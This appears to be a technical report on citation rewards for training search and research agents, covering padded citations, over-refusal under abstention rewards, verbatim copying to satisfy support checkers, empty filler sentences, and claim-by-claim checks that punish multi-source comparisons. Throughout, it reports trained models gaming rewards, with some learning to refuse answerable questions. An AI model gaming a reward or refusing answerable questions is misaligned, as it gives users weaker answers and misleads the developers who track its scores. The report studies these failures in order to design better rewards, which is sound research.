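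The illustrative example suggests that labels are more useful for retraining the checker when they are collected after the policy has trained against it. People who read 100 accepted citations would find about three bad ones before training, which is too few to teach a checker much, and about 54 after training. The retrained checker would then need another round of labels, because the policy would start to adapt to it as well.

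## Whether the reward leads to too many or too few citations

Even with a checker that never makes mistakes, the reward can train a policy to cite too much or too little. The reward formula converts the checker's verdicts into a reward or penalty for each extra citation and each uncited claim, and training adjusts how much the policy cites in response. If extra citations carry no penalty, training doesn't discourage the policy from adding them. If a doubtful citation lowers the reward more than a missing one, the policy scores best by citing only when the citation is almost certainly correct.

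### Why extra citations are often free

A reward for citation recall alone encourages agents to pad their citations, because adding a source to the joined text rarely removes support. The exceptions are when the new source contradicts the claim, or when a classifier with a short input limit cuts off the passage that mattered. Suppose an agent has three snippets, each with an independent 50% chance of supporting a claim. Citing one gives a 50% chance of full recall, and citing all three gives 87.5%. Citing all three therefore raises the agent's expected reward, but the reader may have to open all of them to find a useful one.

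For example, an agent might claim that a bridge opened in 1954 and cite three snippets. One gives the date, but the other two are irrelevant because they describe a different bridge and the city's trams. The table scores this claim and some alternatives under three formulas, assuming that the checker is accurate. The column for Huang and colleagues adds their rewards of plus or minus 0.2 for recall and precision.

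| Sources cited for the claim | ALCE recall | ALCE precision | Huang and colleagues | DR Tulu's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that supports it | 1 | 1 | +0.4 | 1 |
| One that supports it, two irrelevant | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Two that each support it | 1 | 1 | +0.6 | 1 |
| Two irrelevant | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| None | 0 | – | −0.2 | 0 |

Under ALCE, adding two irrelevant citations to a good one leaves recall at 1 but cuts precision to 1/3, because the claim is still supported when either irrelevant snippet is removed. In Huang and colleagues' version, the two extra citations cancel the whole reward for the good one.

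DR Tulu's formula doesn't penalize them, because the joined text contains the date and the judge can reasonably call it relevant and fully supportive. The support prompt that Zhu and colleagues used with the same formula doesn't discourage padding either. It defines full support as a snippet that covers most of the information in the claim, and partial support as one that covers more than half. Those grades depend mainly on how much of the claim the sources cover, not on how much of the cited text is irrelevant.

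Padding can raise DR Tulu's reward, because 0.4 of it depends on the share of cited identifiers that resolve. In the earlier bridge example, the agent invented one of its three identifiers and received a reward of 0.60. If it added three real but irrelevant snippets to the first claim, five of six identifiers would resolve and the reward would rise to 0.67. Removing the unsupported cost figure would earn the same reward and improve the answer. These rewards are calculated from the formula, not measured from DR Tulu's behavior. The evolving rubrics might penalize padding if some answers in a group had much more of it than others.

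ALCE deliberately does not penalize a second source that fully supports a claim. When a developer averages the scores, that source neither helps nor hurts. But Huang and colleagues add up the rewards, so each additional supporting passage earns another 0.2. If all five retrieved passages gave the date, citing all five would earn 1.2, three times as much as citing one.

The trained model made some useless citations, though apparently not to exploit the reward. When asked what spin is in quantum mechanics, it described spin-up and spin-down states from memory and cited two passages, although none of the five it had been given mentioned those states. According to the table, the penalty would have been 0.2 instead of 0.6 if the model had left the sentence uncited. It had probably learned that sentences normally end with a citation, and training hadn't taught it to leave the citation out when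 no passage supports the sentence.

In other training runs, Goyal's model began citing slightly more references, and Arunkumar and colleagues' model learned to cite unnecessary features. These unnecessary features are the clearest measured example of padding, though they were items in a short list rather than documents.

### Few, safe citations

A reward for citation precision alone leads to too few citations instead, because claims without citations don't enter the average. Suppose an answer contains ten claims. The agent has sources for two of them that are each 95% likely to support the claim, and sources for the other eight that are each 70% likely to. If it cites only the two safest, its expected precision is 95% and its expected recall is 19%. If it cites all ten, both are 75%. A precision reward is therefore higher for the answer that leaves eight claims uncited, while the harmonic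 mean of precision and recall is higher for the fully cited answer, at 0.75 compared with 0.32.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026; not the team that designed CaRR) measured a similar trade-off for whole answers in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several facts by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and replying "not enough information" earned a fixed amount that they varied between training runs. The table shows results for agents that had first imitated sample runs.

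| Reward for refusing | Questions refused | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 55.9% | 55.2% |
| 0.2 | 23.9% | 64.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.4 | 33.8% | 70.8% | 46.9% |
| 0.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 43.8% |

As the reward for refusing rose, the agents answered fewer questions and were right more often when they did answer. An agent trained without first imitating sample runs refused 99.9% of questions when the reward for refusing was only 0.05. It probably got so few questions right early on that even this small, certain reward was better than trying. A model that is still bad at citing would face the same choice if a failed citation scored much lower than no citation.

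Without any citation reward, models seem to cite too little more often than too much, at least on factual questions. When Huang and colleagues removed both citation rewards on ASQA, precision fell from 75.0 to 67.5, while recall fell about four times as much. The remaining citations were mostly useful, but far fewer sentences had adequate ones. On ELI5, precision fell by 13 points, about two-thirds as much as recall. Because Huang and colleagues removed the two rewards together, their results don't show what a model would do with only one of them. With both rewards, recall and precision rose steadily on the development questions during reinforcement learning, so neither improved at the other's expense.

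### Claims that need no source

ALCE requires a citation for every sentence. Training a policy on its recall score therefore rewards attaching sources to introductions and summaries, or dropping such sentences. DR Tulu avoids this by giving full marks to an uncited claim if its judge classifies the claim as needing no source.

That exemption could favor bland statements. In the bridge answer, the agent gave no source for the number of cars that cross each day. The table compares four things the agent could do with that figure.

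| Treatment of the traffic figure | Mean F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it without a source | 0.556 | 0.60 |
| Delete it | 0.833 | 0.77 |
| Write "The bridge is an important route" instead | 0.889 | 0.80 |
| Find a snippet that supports it | 0.889 | 0.83 |

If the judge exempts the vague sentence, it gets the same F1 as the sourced figure. Finding a source then adds only 0.03, for one more valid identifier. Adding ten exempt remarks about the importance of bridges would also raise the original answer's reward, from 0.60 to 0.81, without correcting either of its faults.

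This is again an inference from Shao and colleagues' formula. A judge may decide that a claim of importance needs a source, and a rubric that includes traffic volume would reward the figure over the vague sentence. But a rubric covers only a few points, and elsewhere in the report the agent could replace specific claims with vague ones with little loss of reward.

A judge that requires sources for too many claims leads the policy to cite too much. If it requires a citation for the fact that Paris is in France, the policy learns to search for one or to attach any page that mentions Paris. The judge's decisions about which claims need a source therefore have to be checked against those of human readers, separately from its decisions about whether a source supports a claim.

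### Paying for coverage and charging for redundancy

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also included a citation reward, with a penalty meant to stop "citation hacking," their term for an agent citing every document it retrieved. Their agent finishes with a short answer, a justification and a list of document identifiers. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, compares the cited documents with a list of the facts needed to answer the question. Coverage runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of those facts the documents contain. Names, dates and numbers have to match.

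The judge also grades how much of the citation list is redundant or irrelevant. A clean list has a penalty of 0. The penalty is 0.25 if less than about a quarter of the citations are at fault, 0.5 if the share is between a quarter and a half, and 1 if it is higher. The advantage of each answer in its group is then

$$A_i = 2\,\mathrm{Wh}(R) + 3\,\mathrm{Wh}(R_{\text{cov}}) - \mathrm{Wh}(R_{\text{red}})$$

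where *R* is the reward for answering or refusing, $R_{\text{cov}}$ is coverage and $R_{\text{red}}$ is the redundancy penalty. Wh, short for whitening, is the adjustment for the group's mean and standard deviation that basic GRPO makes once, to the total reward. Here each component has its own adjustment, so its original scale no longer matters.

Suppose a group has four correct answers. Two cite half of the necessary facts and nothing else, so their coverage is 0.5 and their penalty is 0. The other two cite everything they retrieved, so their coverage and penalty are both 1. The outcome term is 0 for all four because they are equally correct. The first two get −3 from coverage and +1 from the penalty, for an advantage of −2. The two that cite everything get +3 and −1, for an advantage of +2, because they include the necessary facts that the first two leave out.

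If all four answers have the same coverage, that term drops out, and the penalty alone gives the two clean answers an advantage of +1 and the two padded ones −1. Whitening produces these same values whether the padded answers had a penalty of 0.25 or 1. Padding therefore raises an answer's advantage when it adds coverage and lowers it when it doesn't. That seems a sensible order of priorities, but an agent that isn't sure which document contains a fact still does best to cite several. An agent that cites nothing avoids the redundancy penalty but gets no coverage, which has three times the weight.

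The judge's instructions are stricter than ALCE's in treating a second source for the same fact as redundant, even if it supports the claim by itself. This rule suits short answers to puzzle-like questions better than medical advice, where a reader may want confirmation.

The main experiments compare ways of handling refusals, not versions of the citation reward, so they don't show how much the penalty reduced padding. The method also needs a list of necessary facts for each question. A developer could use the redundancy grade without such a list, but the judge would have to infer which facts were necessary.

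### What readers prefer

Human preferences may not correct a reward that favors padding. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people asked questions, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the better one. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how differences between two answers affect the odds that one beats the other.

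Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209). In the usual form of the model, a one-unit normalized difference in citations would raise an even chance of winning to about 55%. Length had a larger coefficient (0.334), and longer answers have room for more citations, so length may explain part of the preference for more citations.

To see whether people preferred good citations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model label the citations in about 800 conversations. The number of citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27, so voters apparently gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. The number that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Some citations labeled irrelevant accompanied inferences that a reader might have accepted, though they went slightly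 beyond the source. Others were only loosely related to the claim.

These are correlations, and the votes also reflect personal taste. When three experts judged 100 pairs, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. More citations also don't always go with more wins. Models that reason before answering generally did better on the site, although they cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning. Miroyan and colleagues saw such models filter out irrelevant pages in their reasoning.

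Still, a reward model trained on votes like these may reward the number of citations, as Naboulsi's simple preference model did. It would be safer to ask raters to open the sources, or to base the reward for content on votes and the reward for citations on whether the sources support the claims.

The right number of citations also seems to depend on the question. In the site's data, answers averaged 4.2 citations for requests to process a text, 5.7 for factual lookups and 6.9 for recommendations. Zhu and colleagues give a small bonus for having at least six different citations. This may suit long reports, but on a simple factual question it would encourage an agent to add sources it doesn't need.

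### Comparing the remedies

The remedies for padding differ in which extra sources they discourage and how much checking they require. The table applies each remedy to a claim about the bridge.

| Remedy | Two irrelevant extras | A second source that gives the full claim | Two sources that each give half | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE's leave-one-out precision | Penalized | Not penalized | Not penalized | Up to two per citation |
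| Redundancy grade | Penalized | Penalized | Not penalized | At most one per answer |
| Fixed cost per citation | Charged | Charged | Charged | None |
| Cap of three citations per claim | Free | Free | Free | None |

Leave-one-out precision is the most discriminating measure, because it tests each source alone and then tests the claim with that source removed. A claim with three sources can require six checks beyond the first. If all 36 claims in each of the 256 answers per step had three sources, this could add about 55,000 requests to the 18,000 that DR Tulu already makes. It would add far fewer if most claims had one source, since those claims need no further check. A developer could also reduce the number by testing only a random sample of the claims with several sources.

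A fixed penalty per citation doesn't require a judge. Suppose full support for a claim earns 1 and each citation subtracts 0.1. In the earlier example, where each snippet had a 50% chance of supporting the claim, the second snippet raises the chance of support by 25 percentage points, the third by 12.5 and the fourth by about 6. The agent would stop at three citations, or at two if the penalty were 0.2. But the penalty also applies when a claim needs two sources that each support half of it, so the agent may drop the claim.

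The penalty for each citation also has to fit the model's ability. If only one citation in ten supports its claim at the start of training, a penalty of 0.2 makes citing lower the expected reward, and the policy may stop citing before it has learned to do it well. Zhang, Fan and colleagues had a similar problem with their fixed refusal reward and solved it by reducing the reward for refusing questions that an earlier version of the agent could often answer. With their best setting, accuracy on the questions the agent answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy on all questions fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A citation penalty could similarly start low and rise as the policy improves.

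A cap limits the worst cases but does not penalize padding below the limit, so a cap of three would not affect the padded claim about the bridge. A tighter cap can work where each claim needs only one source. Huang and colleagues told their model to attach a single citation to each item in its QAMPARI lists, and report fewer redundant citations there than on the other two datasets. However, they read only ten answers from each dataset. A cap of one would also rule out any claim that depends on two documents. Shao and colleagues similarly reward additional searches only up to the third.

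None of these remedies addresses bland statements. A developer can address them by keeping DR Tulu's test of which claims need a source, but leaving the claims that don't need one out of the average instead of giving them full marks. The vague sentence about the bridge would then earn 0.77, the same as deleting the traffic figure, and ten remarks about the importance of bridges would earn nothing. Deleting the figure would still score higher than leaving it unsourced, so the reward for content has to give the agent a reason to keep specific claims.

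At each checkpoint, a developer can also count the citations per claim and the share of claims with no citations. DR Tulu's F1 is 1 for the well-cited claim, the padded claim and the exempt vague sentence, so the policy could shift from one to another without changing the training reward.

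## Whether the reward pays for copying the source

A policy can also raise a support reward by copying sentences from the pages it cites, even if it gets no better at putting what it has read into its own words. Gao and colleagues had pointed out this weakness in their ALCE measures. Pham and colleagues trained models on a support reward to see how far the copying would go. One model ended up copying almost three-quarters of its words, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14.

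### Why copied sentences pass

A copied sentence is usually supported, because a reader given only the page would find the same sentence there and accept it. The checker is correct to accept it, so even a perfect checker would reward copying. Copying therefore differs from exploits that make a checker less accurate during training.

But a checker can also mistake shared words for support. Suppose a page says, "The bridge that replaced the ferry opened in 1954," and an agent writes, "The ferry opened in 1954." The source contains the claim word for word but doesn't support it. Pham and colleagues cite *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) for the finding that entailment models accept hypotheses that overlap with their premise.

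Pham and colleagues also checked whether newer checkers favor sentences close to the source. They took 21,970 sentences that two untrained models had written mostly in their own words and split them into three groups by how closely each resembled the nearest sentence in the passages.

| Wording | Mean similarity (0 to 1) | Training checker accepts | Held-out checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar third | 0.27 | 74.8% | 73.3% |
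| Middle third | 0.40 | 86.2% | 82.9% |
| Most similar third | 0.57 | 91.4% | 89.2% |

These figures don't separate the effect of real support from that of shared words, because a sentence that stays close to its source is also less likely to contain a mistake. Human labels suggest that much of the difference comes from real support. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote in their own words had errors, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. The rate was 13.7% among the tenth of sentences that copied least and 0.6% among the tenth that copied most.

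Errors in reworded claims may come from inference rather than from the rewording itself. Models may copy when a passage states a fact outright and use their own words when they have to infer something, which is harder to get right.

Pham and colleagues isolated the effect of wording on two judge models that compare whole answers. They used 404 pairs of answers with the same content, one copied and one in a model's own words, and instructed the judges to treat quoting as neither a merit nor a fault. Gemma-4-31B chose the copied version 47.2% of the time, close to even, but Mistral-Small-3.2-24B chose it 62.9% of the time. Because the bias depends on the judge, a developer could run a similar test on a citation checker before training with it.

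### Instructions that ask for near-identical text

A judge model's instructions can add a preference for copying. The prompt that Zhu and colleagues used to train DeepRubric describes full support partly by how much of the claim the snippet covers, then adds, "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical." *LongCite* (2024), a project on answering questions about long documents, similarly reserved the top grade for near-identical text, and *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) still uses *LongCite*'s version. Those two papers use the prompt to evaluate finished answers, so the wording can only distort a score. In DeepRubric, it is part of the training reward, so it can change how the agent writes.

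If a judge takes "almost identical" literally, no grade fits a faithful paraphrase. The wording differs too much from the snippet for full support. Partial support doesn't fit either, because it is for claims with a small portion that the snippet omits or contradicts, and a faithful paraphrase has none.

If the judge rates paraphrased claims as partially supported, each scores 0.667 instead of 1, and an answer that paraphrases everything loses 0.04 of DeepRubric's total reward, about as much as two grades on one of its rubric criteria. GRPO can magnify even this small gap. Zhu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the training objective kept the policy's wording close to that of the starting model. Their main results don't include a measure of copying, so it isn't clear whether the judge followed the phrase or whether the agent copied more as a result.

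Other instructions define support by content. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) told human annotators to mark a statement as fully supported only if the document supported all the information in it. They suggested putting "according to the citation" before the statement, much like the test in Rashkin and colleagues' definition. *InsightRAG* (2026), on generating scientific surveys, has its judge check whether the cited paper supports "every material assertion in the claim."

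*MedCite* (2025), on citations in medical answers, is stricter about terms. Its judge can give a citation full support only if the source directly addresses every key term and concept in the statement. If an article discusses a class of treatments and the claim names one treatment in that class, the citation may earn partial support. The rule is sensible for content, but a judge could misapply it to synonyms and mark down "heart attack" because the source uses "myocardial infarction."

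Removing the phrase about near-identical text from a prompt is easy and would do no obvious harm to a support reward. It wouldn't remove the incentive to copy, though, because copied sentences really are supported more often.

### How much copying is worth

The size of the incentive follows from the definition of the reward. Suppose a fraction *ρ* of an answer's sentences are copied. The checker accepts a fraction $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a fraction $s_a$ of the authored ones, meaning those the model wrote itself. The reward *R* is the share of all sentences that the checker accepts:

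$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, the reward rises in a straight line with the share of copied sentences.

The human labels on RAGTruth give $s_c$ = 0.981 and $s_a$ = 0.878. If 30% of the sentences are copied, the reward is 0.878 + 0.3 × 0.103, or 0.909. If 80% are copied, it is 0.960. The second answer has fewer unsupported sentences, 4.0% instead of 9.1%, so the extra reward doesn't come from checker errors. But 12.2% of the sentences the model writes itself still lack support, and the model has to write its own whenever the sources contain none that fit the question.

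Weaker models can gain more from copying, because they make more mistakes when they write in their own words. On the training questions, the gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.123 for Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the four models that Pham and colleagues tested.

The incentive to copy also affects methods that don't use reinforcement learning. When Pham and colleagues took eight answers from an untrained model and kept the one with the highest reward, the copy share rose for every model on every dataset they tried. Huang and colleagues got most of their improvement from rejection sampling, which selects answers in a similar way. Pham and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues' reward doesn't test whether a sentence was copied, so some of that improvement could have come from copying.

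### Training on support alone

In the main training experiment, each model received a question, a few passages and an instruction to use its own words, and wrote an answer without citation markers. A seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck judged whether the passages as a whole supported each sentence. The training set had 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth.

Pham and colleagues counted a word as copied if it belonged to a run of at least five words that also appeared in the passages, and a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were. They also counted empty sentences, which the checker accepts when it sees only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

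The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. "Empty" is the percentage of the model's own supported sentences that were empty. "Exact match" is the percentage of the expected short answers that appeared in the text.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Empty | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
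| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

With plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers lost more than a third of the expected content. In 81% of the answers, the model wrote no sentences of its own. The answers had shrunk by the end of the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by the midpoint. A developer tracking only the reward would have seen steady improvement, but a string-matching program could have revealed the copying without a judge model.

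Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of finished answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Pham and colleagues preferred whichever answer had the higher support reward, and copying rose with this method too. They then chose pairs in which both answers copied almost equally, so that copying could hardly affect which one was preferred. The copy share still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%.

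The model trained with a KL penalty refused more often. It also wrote more empty sentences, because the reward still favored any sentence the checker couldn't reject. Refusals were much more common on ELI5 and ExpertQA, which were not used in training and where copied text is less useful. The two Qwen models refused 44% to 76% of the questions in those datasets. The two Llama models copied more after training despite the penalty.

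To penalize copying, Pham and colleagues subtracted the copy share times 0.071, the support gap for this model. By the formula for *R*, a copied sentence should then score no more than an authored one. But a fully copied answer with full support scores 0.929, while a one-sentence refusal that the checker accepts can score 1. The checker must have accepted most of the refusals, because if it had rejected them all, a model that refused 64.5% of questions couldn't have averaged above 35.5 for support. Across all the models and test sets, 47.2% of the refusals after this training were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

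Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of 99.8, nearly the maximum, under plain GRPO without copying. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made" and "A song was released," and exact match was 0.5. A developer who looked only for copying would have missed this, because the copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%.

### Crediting only what the model writes

Pham and colleagues' own method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes which sentences earn a reward and what training compares them with. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests. Less than half of its words may be copied, the checker must not accept it from the question alone, and the checker must accept it from the passages. If the checker gives a probability *p* that the passages support it, the credit is

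$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

This score is 0 when the probability is 0.5 or below, about 0.26 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at 1. A sentence that fails the copy test or the empty-sentence test gets 0, no matter how well supported it is.

Basic GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it can reinforce a copied sentence because of the sentences around it. When Pham and colleagues applied it to answers from untrained models, half of the copied sentences were in answers with an advantage of zero, so training would have left them unchanged. Of the rest, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0%, almost the same as the 75.5% for supported, non-empty authored sentences. ASC instead compares each sentence's credit with the credits of all sentences in the group's answers.

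Suppose a group has two answers about a bridge, each three sentences long. The checker assigns 90% confidence to every supported sentence that the model wrote itself. The support reward is 1 for the first answer and 2/3 for the second.

| Sentence | Credit | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1: copied | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Answer 1: "The bridge was built" | 0 | +1 | −1 |
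| Answer 1: authored, supported | 0.85 | +1 | +1 |
| Answer 2: authored, supported | 0.85 | −1 | +1 |
| Answer 2: authored, supported | 0.85 | −1 | +1 |
| Answer 2: authored, unsupported | 0 | −1 | −1 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and the empty one, and it discourages two good sentences in the second answer. ASC reinforces the three good sentences and discourages the rest.

Pham and colleagues tested four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on five question sets, for 20 settings in all. They compared ASC with three alternatives: the support reward with a KL penalty, the support reward with both a KL penalty and a copy penalty, and a sentence reward that, like ASC, scores sentences separately but leaves out the copy and empty-sentence tests. The table gives averages over the five sets for two of the models. The error rate is the share of authored sentences that a judge model, Gemma-4-31B,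 rejected. A held-out checker counted the supported authored sentences.

| Model and reward | Error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |
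| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38.0% | 4.7% |
| KL penalty | 12.5% | 1.10 | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.41 | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.04 | 42.6% | 4.0% |
| ASC | 10.9% | 1.57 | 24.8% | 0.7% |

The error rate alone can be misleading, since the copy penalty gave Qwen3.5-9B the lowest rate only because the model had stopped answering most questions. ASC lowered the error rate in all 20 settings, by 38% at the median, while the number of supported authored sentences rose by 46%. In every setting, the model also copied less, wrote fewer empty sentences and refused less often than before training.

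The sentence reward is the closest of these to Huang and colleagues' approach, and it increased copying in every setting. Scoring each claim separately therefore doesn't remove the incentive to copy. When Pham and colleagues removed only the copy test from ASC, the copy share of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, above where it had started. Without the empty-sentence test, the model's error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

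Human annotators also found fewer errors after training, but a smaller reduction than the judge model did. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two annotators read one authored sentence from each version of Llama-3.1-8B, without knowing which version had written it. They marked 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences and 24.8% of the ASC model's as unsupported, a reduction of about a quarter. The judge model had found a 38% reduction for the same model on ELI5.

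Overall answer quality improved less clearly. Two judge models rated ASC's answers about equal to the untrained models', and rated none of the KL-penalty, copy-penalty or sentence-reward answers better than the untrained models'. The annotators compared 75 pairs and preferred ASC's answer in 22, the untrained model's in 12, and neither in the other 41.

### What the copy test misses

The copy test only matches strings. An agent that copied a sentence and replaced every fifth word would leave no run of five matching words, so its copy share would be zero. Pham and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the ASC models wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained ones in 17 of the 20 settings. The ASC models' authored sentences also didn't cluster just below the threshold. After training, 9.2% had a copy share between 40% and 50%, compared with 11.3% before. Models trained for longer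 might still learn to exploit the loophole.

The test can also reject a sentence that few readers would call copied. Suppose a passage begins, "The bridge opened in May 1954 after eight years of construction." If the agent writes, "The bridge opened in May 1954," all six words match and the sentence gets no reward. "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1954" has no run of five matching words and can get full credit, although it adds almost no information.

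ASC also discourages correct refusals. A judge model found that the passages didn't answer 85% of the questions that the untrained models had refused. The ASC models answered most of these anyway, and the judge usually preferred the refusal.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to research agents. The models had one to five passages per question and didn't search, and their answers averaged about 50 to 110 words. An agent that has read twenty pages has far more sentences to copy from. Copying a sentence also makes it clear which source to cite, so a reward that checks each citation could make copying more advantageous than it was for these models.

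The rewards for agents such as DR Tulu and DeepRubric also include a rubric for content, which should prevent answers from shrinking to 14 words. The rubric wouldn't necessarily prevent copying, because a copied sentence can meet a criterion as well as an original one. Shao and colleagues rely on new rubric criteria to suppress copying.

### Whether copying is a fault

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long and colleagues, 2026), which Pham and colleagues cite, trains models to copy more from retrieved text so that they hallucinate less. The human labels on RAGTruth give this approach some support, since copied sentences had errors about a sixth as often as sentences the models wrote in their own words. A reader can also find a copied sentence on the cited page with a text search, but has to compare a paraphrase with the whole passage. Readers may also need the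 exact wording of a statute or of the dose on a drug label. Pham and colleagues accept that verbatim quotation is preferable in some applications, and say that an ordinary support reward already produces it.

ASC is too severe for such uses. It gives an accurate quotation the same credit as an invented sentence, so training discourages both equally.

Copied sentences may be accurate without being useful, because the source was written to answer a different question from the reader's. According to Pham and colleagues' summary of Liu, Zhang and Liang's early study of search engines that write cited answers, more precise citations went with more copying and lower perceived usefulness. That is only a correlation, but in Pham and colleagues' experiment the training itself raised copying and lowered the share of expected answers. A copied sentence can also lose a qualification that followed it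 in the source.

These arguments mostly concern copying that the reader can't see. A research agent could keep exact quotations apart from its own text, as GopherCite did. A program could then check the quotations without a judge model, and the support reward would apply only to the other sentences. Adding quotations wouldn't raise this reward, but the agent could quote a statute without losing reward, unlike under ASC. The other sentences would still need the copy test, since an agent could leave out the quotation marks.

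## Whether claim-by-claim checks punish synthesis of several sources

Much of what people want from a research report isn't in any single source. A report may compare two findings, combine two steps of an argument, calculate a figure from numbers in different documents, summarize a trend across studies, or point out that sources disagree. A checker that reads one source at a time can reject such statements even when they are correct.

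A sentence can cite two sources without synthesizing them. *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers that cite one another, includes instructions for reviewing questions with two target papers. Reviewers must decide whether the answer needs both papers, and whether it compares, contrasts or combines them or just lists two unrelated facts.

### A comparison that needs two pages

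Suppose one page says that a bridge opened in 1954, and another says that a nearby tunnel opened in 1963. An agent writes, "The bridge opened nine years before the tunnel," and cites both pages. Neither page supports the claim alone, because each mentions only one of the two structures. A reader with both pages only has to subtract, which Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support allows.

ALCE gives this sentence full marks if its classifier can do the subtraction. The joined pages support the claim, so recall is 1. Neither page supports the claim alone, but ALCE counts both citations as relevant because the claim needs both, so precision is also 1. The table shows how other methods score the sentence, and how each method scores an agent that states the two dates in separate sentences without comparing them.

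| Method | What the checker reads at once | Comparison citing both pages | Two sentences, each citing one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC pipeline | One page | 0 of 2 citations pass | 2 of 2 pass |
| DeepResearch Bench | One page | 0 of 2 citations pass | 2 of 2 pass |
| ALCE | All cited passages, then subsets of them | Recall 1, precision 1 | Recall 1, precision 1 |
| DR Tulu | All snippets cited for the claim | F1 of 1 | F1 of 1 |

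Leung and colleagues used the PwC pipeline to test judge models. For each cited page, it checks whether the claim's facts, numbers and dates are "present in the URL content."

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method. A judge model extracts each statement and the web addresses cited for it, and removes duplicates where several statements give the same fact from the same page. It then decides, yes or no, whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of these statement-page pairs that pass, averaged over the benchmark's tasks. Du and colleagues don't say what happens to a statement with two addresses, but their definitions imply that it becomes two pairs, each judged separately. *FS-Researcher* (2026), which describes a research agent tested on the benchmark, also reports a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair.

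The older approach is to join the sources, which *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) describes as a simple way to check claims that need several pieces of evidence. Human annotators in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* had to imagine all of a statement's citations merged into "one big webpage" and decide whether it would fully support the statement.

### What scoring by pairs encourages

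Suppose a report makes eight supported claims with one source each, plus two correct comparisons with two sources each. If each source is checked separately against the whole claim, the four comparison citations fail because neither source supports a comparison alone, and the report scores 8 out of 12, or 67%. The agent can raise this to 100% by deleting the comparisons. It can also keep them and remove their citations, because the DeepResearch Bench measure only covers statements with citations. Readers then lose either the comparisons or the links to their sources.

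DeepResearch Bench evaluates finished reports, so this flaw can lead to agents being misranked but doesn't affect their training. But Leung and colleagues test their pipeline's judges for use in a training reward. With GRPO, an answer that makes sound comparisons could then score below one that only lists facts, and training would make comparisons less common.

People who design systems around such a judge already respond to this incentive. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a program that writes fact-checking articles for a shared task. The judge, a Llama model, reads one sentence and the text of one cited page, and rejects the sentence if the page doesn't support some detail in it. When the designers added the reviewer's name to the cited sentence, their citation scores fell by 0.037. The lower scores were correct, because the cited page didn't name the reviewer. The designers then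 allowed only additions that the cited page supported, such as "According to" and the source's name. The articles come from a fixed template, and no language model writes any of the body text. This is a sensible way to score well with this judge, but a sentence built this way can't include a comparison with another page.

### Useful sources that ALCE counts as irrelevant

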